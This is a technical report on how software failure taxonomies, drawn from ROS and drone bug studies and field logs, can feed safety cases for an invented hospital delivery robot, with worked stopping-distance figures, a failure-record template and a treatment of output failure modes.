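# From Software Failure Taxonomies to Safety Cases for Robots That Work Near People

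## Faults, failures, hazards and safety cases

A software failure taxonomy classifies the ways programs go wrong. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Software engineers build the taxonomies, mostly from bug reports. Manufacturers write the safety cases, and independent assessors, regulators or customers decide whether to accept them. Robots that work near people need both, because software largely determines how they move around people, and whoever lets a robot into a hospital ward has to know what happens when its software goes wrong.

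It takes work to connect bug lists to safety cases, because bug lists record what developers had to repair, safety cases are about injuries, and most bugs injure nobody. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop with 30 participants, concludes that assuring autonomous systems is still an unresolved problem. Part of the trouble is that software researchers and machine safety engineers use some of the same words for different things.

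### The delivery robot

The example throughout is an invented robot that carries medicines and samples along hospital corridors. It weighs 80 kg, drives at 1.2 m/s (an easy walking pace) and brakes at 1.5 m/s². A safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam around and measures the distance to whatever reflects it, monitors a field reaching 1.0 m ahead. A separate safety controller commands a stop 0.2 s after the scanner detects something in the field. Navigation runs on ROS, the Robot Operating System.

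From full speed the robot needs this much room to stop:

1.2 × 0.2 + 1.2² / (2 × 1.5) = 0.24 + 0.48 = 0.72 m

That leaves 0.28 m of the field unused. The braking itself takes 0.8 s, so the robot is at rest 1.0 s after detection.

Stopping for a person in the field is a safety function. The general standard for machine safety is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), known as ISO 12100. The draft of its next edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. (DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists another draft, open for comment until 14 September 2026.) If the robot's delivery log crashes, nobody is in more danger, so logging is not a safety function.

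Designers have to specify such a function in detail, as the German accident insurers explain in DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide to the standard for safety-related control systems. The Italian site Certifico reproduces the list of required details. For the delivery robot, the main entries would be an object in the 1.0 m field as the triggering event, braking as the required reaction, standstill as the safe state, and a response time of 1.0 s from the demand to the safe state. The function must be active whenever the robot drives itself. The list also includes the required performance level, a grade of dependability from a to e.

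### How ROS passes messages

ROS is open-source software that usually runs on Linux and lets developers assemble a robot from many separate programs, called nodes. *ROBUST* (Timperley, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2024), a study of 221 bugs in seven ROS-based systems, describes how nodes communicate. Most messages travel over named channels called topics. A node can publish a message on a topic at any time, even if no node is subscribed to it, and each subscribing node runs a callback function when the message arrives. With a service, a client node sends a request to one server node and blocks until it receives the response. Actions suit longer jobs, such as driving to a ward, because the client can follow progress and cancel. Parameters hold settings, such as a speed limit.

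On the delivery robot, a localisation node publishes the robot's position on one topic. A planning node subscribes to that topic and publishes velocity commands on another, and a driver node turns the commands into wheel speeds. The planner's code does not refer to the driver, so developers can replace the driver, or remap a topic name at start-up without changing the source code.

Topic names are plain strings, and ROS usually cannot catch a wrong one before the robot runs. If somebody misspells the velocity topic in the planner's configuration, the planner still publishes its commands, but the driver does not receive them. The robot may then stop or continue at its last commanded speed, depending on whether the driver's developers anticipated this case. Parameters can be worse because, as Timperley and colleagues point out, a node that reads an undefined parameter may get a default value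 without any warning.

The protective stop takes a different route, from the scanner to the safety controller to the brakes, and no ROS topic carries it.

### From a line of code to an injury

The usual definitions in computing come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure. It usually first arises inside the system, where users cannot see it. A fault is the cause of an error and stays dormant until something activates it.

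A bug in Kobuki, the wheeled base under a popular teaching robot, shows the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. In February 2013 a contributor reported that when the base was told to reverse slowly while turning left, it turned right instead. Timperley and colleagues trace the problem to a velocity calculation in one file, diff_drive.cpp, which the developers corrected three days later. The wrong calculation is the fault. It lay dormant as long as the base drove forwards. A command to reverse very slowly activated it and produced an error, a wrong turning value in memory. Many errors never cause a failure, because later code overwrites or rejects the bad value. This one reached the wheels, and the base failed by turning the wrong way. The way a failure appears at an output is called its failure mode. Here the mode was a wrong value; the others are omission, commission, early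 and late.

The bug record ends there, with nobody hurt. Suppose the delivery robot used the same driver and had to back out of a lift. It swings right instead of left, towards the wall where a patient with a walking frame is waiting. The scanner's field lies ahead of the robot, so the safety function never triggers. The robot pushes the frame aside, and the patient falls and breaks a hip.

ISO has terms for this second half of the chain. Harm is physical injury or damage to health, here the broken hip. The contact is the hazardous event, and the patient's presence within reach of the robot is the hazardous situation. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. A hazard is any potential source of harm, a definition so broad that it includes the robot's ordinary motion. For software work, a narrower definition is more useful, in which a hazard is a state of the robot that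 can lead to injury in foreseeable circumstances. "Reversing towards an unmonitored space where people stand" is such a state, and an engineer can ask which software outputs would cause it.

The word "fault" means different things in the research literature and in the standards. Electropedia's *fault* (2015), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a fault as a state, the inability to perform as required. Electropedia's *failure* (2015) defines a failure as the event that results in that state. So a relay fails first and has a fault afterwards, whereas in computing a fault may be in the code for years before anything fails. The draft revision of ISO 12100 adopts the IEC wording. The IEC allows for faults that come from a deficient specification or design, but it has no separate word for the incorrect line of code, which is what one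 most needs to name in software. The computing definitions are older than the current IEC entries and have held up. *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)* (Ladkin, 2015) records that when a colleague asked the safety specialist Peter Ladkin whether they were still useful, he said yes. From here on, this report uses the computing order of fault, then error, then failure.

### Reliability and safety

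Reliability is the ability to perform a required function without failing, under stated conditions and for a stated time. Safety concerns harm, and a system can easily have one property without the other.

If the delivery robot's scanner mistakes reflections from a polished floor for obstacles, the robot might halt thirty times in a shift and deliver medicines late. The hospital would be right to return it as unreliable, but it may well be safe, since a stationary robot seldom injures anyone. Whether stopping is safe depends on the robot's location and job. A robot that halts across a corridor can delay a resuscitation team. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, analyses a robotic walking aid that helps frail patients to their feet. If a patient starts to rise while the robot is out of position, the patient can fall even if the robot is stationary.

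The hospital's technician could prevent the nuisance stops by shortening the monitored field to 0.6 m. This would make deliveries more reliable, but the robot needs 0.72 m to stop, so it would run into people.

The opposite case is a robot that does exactly what its specification says. The delivery robot always stops within 0.72 m after detecting a person, and its code has no mistakes. But whoever chose the 1.0 m field assumed the person would be standing still. If a visitor looking at a phone walks straight towards the robot at 1.2 m/s, they meet about 0.43 s after detection, when the robot has slowed only to about 0.85 m/s. Anyone approaching head-on at more than 0.28 m/s will touch the robot before it has stopped. The fault is a missing requirement, and Avižienis and colleagues would still call this a failure, because their definition includes cases where the specification did not adequately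 describe what the system was for.

Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software in safety-critical systems for about 40 years, writes in a column for Communications of the ACM that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. She says that none of the hundreds she has seen came from wrongly implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe. One of her examples is the inertial reference software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

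If she is right, a catalogue of coding bugs misses most of the danger. Her experience deserves a lot of weight, but it may not fully apply to robots. Accident reports from fields such as aerospace describe software that had already been heavily checked, which removes many coding faults before they can hurt anyone. Robot software often gets much less checking. Timperley and colleagues counted 156 repaired bugs in the *ROBUST* collection that caused failures at start-up or while running, and only 15 of them came with a test case. It is also hard to call any set of requirements "complete", because with enough hindsight almost any coding fault can be redescribed as a requirement that nobody wrote down. It therefore makes sense to look for both coding faults and missing requirements.

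### Why software failures are systematic

Brake pads wear out and relay contacts weld shut. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but tests on many relays give a usable failure rate. Code does not wear out, and its failures are systematic. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015) defines these as failures that occur consistently under particular conditions. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry taken from the functional safety standard IEC 61508, adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures, the documentation or something similar can eliminate them. The Kobuki bug caused this kind of failure. A new base with the same driver would also have turned the wrong way, and correcting the calculation fixed the problem.

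Some software failures still look random. When two threads use the same memory without proper synchronisation, the outcome depends on which one reaches it first, and the failure may appear once a month. It would recur under the same conditions, but these depend on timing differences of microseconds and are hard to reproduce on purpose.

A second relay helps protect people because both relays are unlikely to fail in the same minute, but a second computer running the same program will make the same mistake at the same moment, given the same inputs. A long period without failures doesn't prove much by itself either, since the conditions that trigger a failure may not have occurred yet. Schäbe (2025), in *Systematic Failures and Proability*, names hazard analysis as a main instrument against systematic failures, together with deriving measures to reduce the risk and writing them into the specification.

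### What a safety case contains

A safety case has a top claim, supporting claims under it, and evidence at the bottom. It also states the context in which the claims hold and the assumptions behind them. Many authors draw the structure in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York originated in the early 1990s. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club in Britain, calls a claim a goal and a reference to a piece of evidence a solution. Between a goal and its sub-goals the author can put a strategy, which explains the reasoning, for example "argument over each identified hazard". Three boxes are enough for a fragment about the delivery robot:

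```
GOAL G1
The robot comes to rest before it touches
a person standing still in its path.
   |
   |-- in context of --> CONTEXT C1
   |                     Dry, level corridor floor;
   |                     speed no higher than 1.2 m/s.
   |
   |-- supported by ---> SOLUTION Sn1
                         Report of stopping tests
                         from 1.2 m/s.
```

A reviewer can now challenge each part of the argument, asking whether the testers used worn brakes as well as new ones, or whether the cleaners ever leave the floor wet. The visitor with the phone raises a harder objection. G1 may be true, but it covers only people who stand still, so it cannot by itself support a higher claim that the robot is acceptably safe in a corridor. A stated reason for doubting a claim or its evidence is called a defeater. SCSC acknowledges that the notation documents an argument but does not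 make it true. Full safety cases contain many argument fragments like this one, and authors often start from reusable argument patterns.

Engineers first collect and classify a robot's software failures. They restate them as failure modes at the outputs of components, identify the ones that can hurt someone, trace how those spread, and test the analysis by deliberately inserting faults. Laws and standards then determine how dependable each safety function must be, and designers separate those functions from the autonomy software. Engineers next write the safety argument, working out what they can claim about learned components and how far test hours and field experience support the argument. Reviewers check the finished safety case against the bug record and accidents.

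## Collecting and classifying a robot's software failures

After a year of deliveries, there will be two records of the hospital robot's failures. The manufacturer's developers keep an issue tracker of faults they had to repair. The ward staff log the times the robot got stuck, went the wrong way or needed rescuing. The two records overlap less than one might expect. Many tracker entries concern bugs that stopped the software from compiling, so they never affected the robot on the ward. The ward log covers flat batteries, blocked lifts and many incidents described as "robot confused", usually without showing which program went wrong.

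Researchers have built taxonomies from both kinds of record. A taxonomy can only have categories for things that somebody wrote down, so anyone reusing one should find out which kind of record it came from.

### Bugs in seven ROS systems

For ROS robots, the most useful study of issue trackers is probably ROBUST, because each of its 221 bugs comes with a detailed description and a software image that recreates the faulty version. Timperley and colleagues chose seven systems they knew well: the Kobuki base, the TurtleBot that sits on it, the Care-O-bot service robot, drivers for Universal Robots and Motoman industrial arms, the MAVROS bridge to drone autopilots, and geometry2, a library that converts positions between coordinate frames. They searched the trackers and code histories for labels such as "bug" and words such as "fix". In unclear cases, they met to decide whether the problem came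 from a deliberate design decision or from a mistake or omission.

The five researchers first tried to sort the bugs with the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, but it deals mainly with security and did not fit most of them. They instead derived categories from the bugs themselves. Two researchers coded each bug independently, inventing codes as needed. The group then agreed on one codebook, recoded everything with it, and settled the remaining disagreements in meetings of all five. For each bug, they coded the fault, the immediate failure of a piece of software, and the eventual effect on the whole system.

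| Level | Category | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | General programming, such as wrong logic or a missing feature | 123 |
| | Build, deployment and orchestration | 77 |
| | Evolution: something changed and the rest of the code did not follow | 37 |
| | Run-time configuration, such as a wrong parameter or topic name | 28 |
| | Concurrency | 20 |
| | Models, such as wrong robot dimensions, coordinate frames or units | 20 |
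| | Systems: operating system, firmware or device | 8 |
| Software-level failure | Behavioural: wrong results without a crash or hang | 68 |
| | Build | 54 |
| | Crashing | 40 |
| | User experience | 20 |
| | Liveness: the program hangs | 15 |
| | Network | 7 |
| | Performance | 2 |
| System-level failure | Behaving incorrectly | 44 |
| | Loss of functionality | 42 |
| | Unresponsive to the operator | 26 |
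| | Monitoring: the operator sees a wrong or incomplete state | 11 |
| | Degraded performance | 7 |

A bug could have several fault labels and several system-level labels, so the totals for each of these exceed the number of bugs. It could have at most one software-level label, and 15 bugs have none.

Of the 44 bugs that made a robot behave incorrectly, for example by turning the wrong way, 36 began as behavioural failures in a component. A watchdog that only detects crashed programs would miss nearly all of those 36. It would do better with the 26 bugs that made a robot unresponsive, because 20 of them began with a crash or a hang.

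Nearly half of the bugs, 106 of 221, had no meaningful effect on the system. Of these, 63 appeared while developers were building the software, before any robot could run it. The other 43 appeared after that stage but had no noticeable effect on the robot. In one of them, Kobuki's software handled a problem correctly but logged it as an error, which misled users. A team using a bug tracker for safety work can set most build failures aside early. It should be more cautious about dismissing failures like the other 43, since a failure that has no effect on one robot may affect another with the same component.

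Safety engineers most want the system-level counts, but these are the least reliable. The seven projects mostly supply components for other people's robots, and people who report a bug in a driver often don't mention what the robot was doing. In such cases, Timperley and colleagues made what they call an "educated guess" from experience, but they don't report how many times they did this.

They also reported errors in their labels. When they recoded a random 30 bugs at the end, six had one label wrong or missing, so 80% of the bugs had no label errors and 97% of the individual labels were right. The same people had written the codebook, so outsiders might have agreed with them less often. The breakdown by system adds up to only 208 bugs, perhaps because some of the bugs in the text come from other software, including confidential projects.

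The shortage of tests also makes failures harder to classify. Without a test that specifies exactly which conditions trigger a failure, a coder has to work out the trigger from the bug report and the repair. Only 15 of the 156 repairs had a test, even though the researchers counted any repair that changed a file with "test" in its path and checked the rest by hand.

### Bugs between components

Two components can each work as their developers intended and still fail together. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, looked for these interaction bugs in ten active ROS projects. They searched the projects' 1,402 closed reports with a bug label for words such as "topic", "callback" and "hardware", read the results, and found 364. They then analysed a random third of these (121 bugs).

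Of the 121 bugs, 83 arose within the software, 18 between software and hardware, and 20 between the robot and its environment. Of the software bugs, 23 came from connecting nodes wrongly, as with the misspelled topic name on the delivery robot. Another 17 came from messages that broke the agreed format or from wrong assumptions about incoming data, 12 from poor synchronisation, and 11 from misuse of the ROS executor, which decides when callback functions run. Half of the hardware bugs involved mismanaging a device, such as assigning the same joint to several controllers. Nine of the 20 environmental bugs were in collision detection.

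Three researchers labelled the 121 bugs but could establish the effect on the robot for only 86. Crashes were the most common effect, with 27 cases. Four bugs made the robot plan a path straight through an obstacle, and seven prevented it from ending an action properly. One of those seven left the robot driving at its last commanded velocity.

These figures don't give the share of interaction bugs in ROS software, because the keywords affected what the researchers found, and they left out reports that had no repair or that they could not fully understand. Those exclusions are reasonable in a study of causes and repairs, but a safety assessor would want to know about failures that nobody has explained or fixed.

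### Bugs in drone autopilots

Several studies cover ArduPilot and PX4, two open-source autopilots for drones. In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) reviewed 394 bug reports that developers had resolved between 2016 and 2019. They discarded 29 about development tools and 150 that were duplicates, false alarms, too vague or unrelated to the control software, which left 215.

Semantic bugs, meaning wrong logic without a preceding hardware fault, made up 68% of the 215 bugs, but 90% of these had no symptoms. Sensor bugs, in which the software mishandles a sensor's failure, made up 20% of all the bugs but 40% of those that crashed the drone. A manager who divided testing time by the number of bugs would therefore give sensor failures half the time warranted by their share of the bugs that caused crashes.

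The counts also depend on what developers have already looked for. Both projects ran Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors, and Taylor and colleagues think this kept the number of memory bugs down. But monthly scans of ArduPilot with the code scanner Coverity found 889 defects over four years, according to *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026). Most of the defects involved memory access, memory leaks, uninitialised variables and corrupted data, and 431 were still unresolved when the regular scans ended in 2019. A scanner finds suspicious code whether or not it has ever caused a failure, so its results don't belong in a count of reported bugs.

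Konapalli and colleagues also summarise a 2021 study in which Wang's team examined 569 autopilot bugs. The study sorts drone-specific bugs into eight categories, including wrong parameter limits, misused formulas and mismatches between hardware and software. Timperley and colleagues say Wang's team considered only 168 of the 569 bugs specific to drones. All eight categories fit somewhere in the ROBUST scheme, but neither Wang's taxonomy nor a broader one covering self-driving cars and drones has ROBUST's category for evolution. Timperley and colleagues attribute this to the autopilots and car software being mostly self-contained, whereas a ROS robot depends on many packages that other people keep changing. The delivery robot's manufacturer should therefore keep the evolution category, even if a taxonomy from another field seems tidier without it.

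These studies don't settle how much missing requirements matter. *Results of the Survey* (2017) asked people who work with robots how often different kinds of bug caused system failures. Hardware came first, followed by a group that included configuration, coordination, deployment and general logic. The median answer was that specification problems rarely caused a failure. Nancy Leveson holds that virtually all software-related accidents stem from unsafe requirements. The survey seems to contradict her, but it covered failures of any kind, not just accidents. People may also fail to recognise a missing requirement. When the visitor with the phone walks into the delivery robot, whoever logs the collision will probably attribute it to the visitor rather than to a missing requirement.

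### Measuring agreement between coders

If two people sort the same failures differently, the counts depend on who did the sorting. The simplest check is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but this can be misleading when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement to expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two engineers sort 100 failures of the delivery robot into "software" and "hardware", and each puts 90 under software. By chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the cases. If they actually agree on 88, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Kappa is low despite the 88% agreement because the engineers have little shared idea of what counts as a hardware failure.

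Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, studied 885 bugs from 80 projects for robots controlled by AI agents, including Unitree's robots and Nvidia's GR00T N1, a model for humanoids. Six researchers worked in three pairs. In each round, the members of a pair labelled 100 bugs separately, then compared their labels and discussed them until they agreed. The researchers report an average kappa of 0.769, which is good for a task like this. But kappa only measures consistency, so two coders with the same wrong idea of how a planner works will still agree closely.

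The most common symptoms were crashes (170), display errors (136), unreliable output from the AI agent (104) and abnormal movements (89). The totals don't agree. The text gives 316 robot-specific symptoms out of 840, but the rows for those symptoms add up to 348, and the percentages beside them imply a total of about 941. The category of 42 "conflicts and collisions" would interest a safety assessor most, but it includes collisions in simulation, so readers can't tell from it how often a physical robot hit something.

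### Failures in use

Other taxonomies start from what went wrong for a robot at work or for the people around it. Carlson and Murphy's (2005) taxonomy covers field robots, such as those for urban search and rescue. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* (Thierauf and Scheutz, 2026) describes it as dividing failures into physical and human ones. Physical failures are classified by subsystem, such as a sensor or the power supply. Human failures come either from the design or from interaction with the robot during operation. The taxonomy also covers whether an operator can repair the robot in the field and whether the failure is terminal, meaning it ends the deployment.

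Software faults are hard to classify in this scheme. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of how people respond to robot failures, classifies them as physical. But a programming mistake is also a human error in design, so two careful annotators could classify the same crash differently. Anyone who adopts the scheme needs a written rule for such cases.

Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) divide failures in human-robot interaction mainly into technical failures and interaction failures. Technical failures come from hardware or software. Interaction failures include human mistakes, trouble from an uncertain environment, and violations of social norms. If the delivery robot drives between a doctor and a patient who are talking, its code may be working as intended and the developers' tracker would have no entry for the incident, but this scheme would count it as an interaction failure.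 The scheme also covers a failure's severity, how often and under what conditions it occurs, and what people can observe.

*RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of medical robot failures that draws on three years of field studies in emergency rooms, likewise separates the system's perspective from the user's. People may perceive a failure even when the hardware and software are working correctly. This can matter for safety because a nurse who thinks a delivery robot has frozen may step in front of it just as it starts moving again.

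Thierauf and Scheutz themselves used reports from about 450 dives of Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle. After each dive the operators write a short account of what they planned, what happened and why the dive ended. The taxonomy has three dimensions:

- The cause is hardware, software, the environment or a human.
- The condition relates the failure to some state of the robot or its surroundings: whether the failure came before, during or after that state, whether it was constant or intermittent, and whether the state caused it or merely coincided with it.
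- The effect is abortive if the mission had to end, deviative if the robot did something other than planned, and degradative if nothing noticeable has changed yet but performance may suffer later.

Any departure from the plan counted as a failure event. Of 445 dives, 253 had none, 168 had at least one but achieved their main aim, and 24 ended in an abort. Failure events therefore occurred in 43% of dives, but 95% of all dives succeeded. The dives totaled about 5,400 hours, with roughly one abort every 225 hours. This rate can't be calculated from a bug tracker, which doesn't record the hours when everything worked.

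Thierauf and Scheutz report that no single cause accounts for most of the failures, but they don't give a count for each cause. They add that static records are a poor basis for judging conditions and causality, which generally takes live access to the robot. Sentry also works in the deep sea, far from bystanders, so while its reports can help a team structure its own records, they don't help much with the injuries a robot could cause in a corridor.

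### Language models as coders

Thierauf and Scheutz had two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, answer a fixed series of questions about each dive report, such as whether the cause was hardware, software, environmental or human. The models fully agreed on 264 of 387 categorisations, or 68%, and the researchers resolved the other 123 themselves.

The 68% measures how often two models gave the same answers, not how accurate those answers were, and it isn't corrected for chance. Full agreement over several steps is a demanding standard, though. The disagreements worry me less, since people looked at those.

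The greater risk is in the cases where the two models agreed, because nobody would have checked a mistake that both made. A team that copies this method should also have a person code a random sample of those cases.

In many of the disagreements, GPT-4o classified a dive as a failure because something had gone wrong, while Claude classified it as a success because the robot had recovered and finished the job. The researchers wanted to keep such events, so they asked Claude a further question about deviations and counted those dives as containing a failure. The disagreements showed that the word "failure" was ambiguous, which would probably have caused trouble for human coders too.

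Language models can also propose the categories. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) describes a method in which one model explains each failure and another groups the explanations. The researchers tried it on kitchen manipulation, dashcam videos of car crashes and indoor navigation. Only the kitchen tasks had expert taxonomies to compare the categories against quantitatively. For navigation, the closest of the three to a delivery robot's work, the researchers could judge only whether the categories were coherent and useful.

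### Recent evidence on service robots and humanoids

Most of the recent failure data on humanoids and other general-purpose robots comes from benchmarks and laboratory trials. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) analyses 4,772 failed attempts at robot tasks by how far the robot got, what went wrong and the root cause. Cognitive root causes account for 28 to 38% of the failures in three sets of tasks, but for under 8% in ten others, including HumanoidBench. The paper cautions against treating these shares as failure rates. A robot that fails twice in a thousand attempts, once through bad reasoning, is very reliable even though half of its failures are cognitive.

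A taxonomy built only from simulated runs can miss whole categories of failure. *Humanoid Hanoi* (2026), a study of a humanoid that stacks boxes, reports two that its simulated runs would not have revealed. The physical robot sometimes misjudged which way it was facing, which never happened in simulation because the simulated robot received its true position instead of estimating it from markers and its own movement. In a simpler set-up, the physical robot completed five trials in a row, but a reset due to motor heating ended the sixth.

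Failure counts from real deployments need a measure of exposure, such as hours of operation. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 robots that learned manipulation tasks together. A local fault occurred about every 22 minutes across the fleet, which is about one fault per 35 robot-hours if all 96 were running. Faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time.

Counting idle hours can greatly change the result. *AutoInspect* (2024) reports on a walking inspection robot that spent 49 days at a research facility. Leaving out minor cases, the mean time between interventions was 78 hours. But the robot was on missions for only 13 hours, so the 78 hours must include idle time. Over 49 full days, or 1,176 hours, a mean of 78 hours implies about 15 interventions. If all of them happened on missions, staff had to step in about every 52 minutes of mission time. The 2017 survey had the same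 problem, as some respondents counted idle time despite instructions not to.

### Choosing categories for the delivery robot

The delivery robot's manufacturer can use more than one taxonomy. The ROBUST fault themes suit its issue tracker because they come from ROS code. Chen and colleagues' division into software, hardware and environment helps to locate mismatches between components. For the ward log, the three effects from the Sentry study are a good start, but they measure damage to the mission. A robot that brushes against a visitor and then delivers its medicines on time has completed its mission, yet for safety purposes this is worse than stopping safely and aborting the delivery. The log therefore needs a separate field for the effect on people.

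Before anyone classifies the whole archive, two people should separately code the same 50 or so records, ideally one who knows the software and one who knows the ward. They can then calculate kappa for each field. A low value often means that a definition is unclear, and discussing the disagreements usually shows which one. After rewriting the definitions, they should code a fresh sample, because they would remember what they had agreed on for the old one. It also helps to decide in advance which fields can take several labels, since a failure may well have two faults behind it and making coders choose one loses information.

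Every taxonomy needs an "other" category, and somebody should read through the failures in it every few months. If a third of all failures have ended up there, the taxonomy no longer fits the robot.

### What to record for each failure

The ROBUST records have many of the fields a team needs, including the stage at which the failure occurred, the robot's task, who reported the bug, how someone detected it, and the files developers changed. But they were for software research and have no fields for people nearby or hours of operation. The template below adds both. The example is an invented failure of the delivery robot.

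| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Robot, software version and configuration | Robot 3, release 4.2, standard ward settings |
| Time, place and task | 3 November, 14:12, corridor B, carrying medicines |
| Expected behaviour | Stop after a nurse cancels the delivery |
| Observed behaviour, with measurements | Drove on at 1.2 m/s for 2.5 s, covering 3.0 m |
| Component and output where the failure appeared | Planner stopped publishing velocity commands; driver kept repeating the last one |
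| Triggering conditions | Cancellation arrived during route planning; recurred in 2 of 9 attempts |
| Fault | Planner mishandles cancellation; driver has no time limit for old commands |
| People nearby | One porter behind the robot, nobody ahead |
| State of the safety functions | Protective stop active but not triggered |
| Effect on people and on the task | No contact; delivery abandoned |
| Detection and recovery | Porter pressed the emergency stop; restart took 6 minutes |
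| Basis for each statement | Movement from recorded data; people from the porter's account; fault confirmed by a test |
| Exposure | 410 hours of self-driving and 1,900 deliveries since release 4.2 |
| Classification | Codebook version 3, two coders, no disagreement |
| Repair and test | Both faults corrected; cancellation test added |

The developers might have recorded all this in their tracker as "planner crashes on cancel, fixed". That entry is enough to find the code change, but a safety engineer could not tell from it that the robot had kept moving, or how far.

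Fault and failure are easy to confuse and need separate fields. Timperley and colleagues' sample record for the Kobuki turning bug swaps the two, listing the calculation mistake under the failure codes and the unintended motion under the fault codes.

The basis for each statement is included because ROBUST contains educated guesses. Guessing is often unavoidable, and it does little harm as long as later readers can tell a guess from a measurement. Automatic recording reduces the need to guess. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022), about robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals, describes a remote interface where operators can consult a robot's black-box data to diagnose a failure. The delivery robot's recorder should save at least the minute before each failure, because the messages that explain it may be gone by the time a technician arrives.

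To measure exposure, the team has to define which hours count. *The STRANDS Project* (2016), which covers service robots that ran for weeks in everyday environments, measured how long a robot stayed available until it suffered an unrecoverable failure or an expert had to intervene without being asked. It also measured the percentage of time the robot spent working autonomously, because a robot that does nothing can easily stay available for a month. The delivery robot's team should record self-driving hours and the number of deliveries, and keep charging time separate.

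Each occurrence of a failure should have its own entry, linked to the fault once someone has found it. Developers tend to merge duplicate reports, which makes sense for repairs but hides how often the failure happens. Counting entries, however, can overstate the number of separate faults. The interventions in *AutoInspect* came in clusters, probably because one configuration or hardware problem kept causing failures. Several came from a localisation bug that appeared only after the robot had run for a long time and heat had slowed the processor. Without the running time and temperature in the record, these failures might have looked random and unrelated.

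### How poor records show

An outsider can often recognise poor records without knowing much about the robot. If every entry gives "software" as the cause and "restarted" as the remedy, nobody investigated the failures. If the log has collisions but no near misses, staff probably report only what they cannot avoid reporting. A sudden drop in recorded failures after a busy month may mean that the robot improved, or that the porter who filled in the forms was away. Comparing the ward log with the automatic recordings for a few random days will usually show which explanation is right.

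Many unknowns are another warning sign, although recording "unknown" is better than making up an answer. *Embodied First Exam* lists 448 failures for which the status of at least one stage was unreadable. Leaving them out without saying so would have made the remaining percentages look more certain than they were.

Gaps in failure data can go unnoticed until someone needs a number. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) simulates how a hospital could share deliveries between robots and staff. The model assumes that a robot completes 98% of its missions without failure and takes 12 minutes on average to recover from one, and the paper states that these figures do not come from robot data. It also tests success rates from 95% to 99.5%, which would mean anywhere from ten failures a day to one in a hospital with 200 robot deliveries a day.

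## Restating bugs as failure modes at a component's output

Suppose the delivery robot's bug tracker has an entry labelled "concurrency fault" because two threads in the localisation node share memory unsafely. A developer can use the label to decide where to look and what kind of repair to try, but a safety engineer can't use it to judge whether anyone is in danger. The node might crash and stop publishing positions, publish them half a second late, or publish a position that mixes old and new coordinates. Each of these failures would affect a patient in the corridor differently.

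A programming mistake can hurt someone only through the component's output. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, in *Software Safety Arguments*, therefore judge software failures by what they contribute to the hazards of the whole system. Examining outputs is also more practical, because nobody can list every mistake a programmer might make, but an engineer can check every output for the few basic ways it can go wrong.

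### The five failure modes

The scheme treats each output as a service, meaning a particular value delivered within a particular interval. The safety controller's commands to the brakes can fail in five ways:

- Omission: there is no output when one is due. A person enters the field and the controller sends no braking command.
- Commission: there is an output when none is due. The controller brakes for a reflection in an empty corridor.
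- Early: the right output comes too soon. After a stop, the controller releases the brakes before the person has left the field.
- Late: the right output comes after its deadline. The braking command takes 0.5 s instead of 0.2 s, so the robot needs 1.08 m to stop, and the field reaches only 1.0 m.
- Wrong value: the output comes on time with the wrong content. The controller commands half the usual braking, and the robot needs 1.20 m.

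These definitions work only if somebody has specified the correct output. A braking command is late once it misses its 0.2 s deadline. It endangers a person standing still at the edge of the field only if it is more than about 0.23 s late, because the robot has 0.28 m to spare. If the specification has no deadline, two engineers may well classify the same delay differently.

The five words come from research on computer failures. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, compares two earlier classifications. Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava regarded omission as a special case of both timing and value failures, since a missing message can be treated as infinitely late or as having an empty value. Bondavalli and Simoncini separated timing failures from value failures, and divided wrong values into those the receiver can detect and those it can't. Pumfrey started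 from their classes and added commission, which made six. Weaver and colleagues treat wrong value as a single class and make its subdivision optional, which leaves five.

The Safety Critical Systems Club's catalogue of reusable safety arguments includes the same five failure modes, with a separate pattern for arguing that each one is absent. The arguments are separate because each failure mode needs different evidence. For example, an analysis of the longest time the code can take to run helps rule out late outputs, but it doesn't help show that the values are right.

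### Five bugs restated

The bug that made the Kobuki base turn the wrong way while reversing is the easiest to restate as a failure mode, because the turning command had a wrong value. Timperley and colleagues describe another Kobuki bug, in which a repeated calculation lost precision when it converted a decimal number to a short integer. In special cases, this made the base move in the opposite direction. The two bugs need different repairs, but both produce wrong values in the commands to the wheels.

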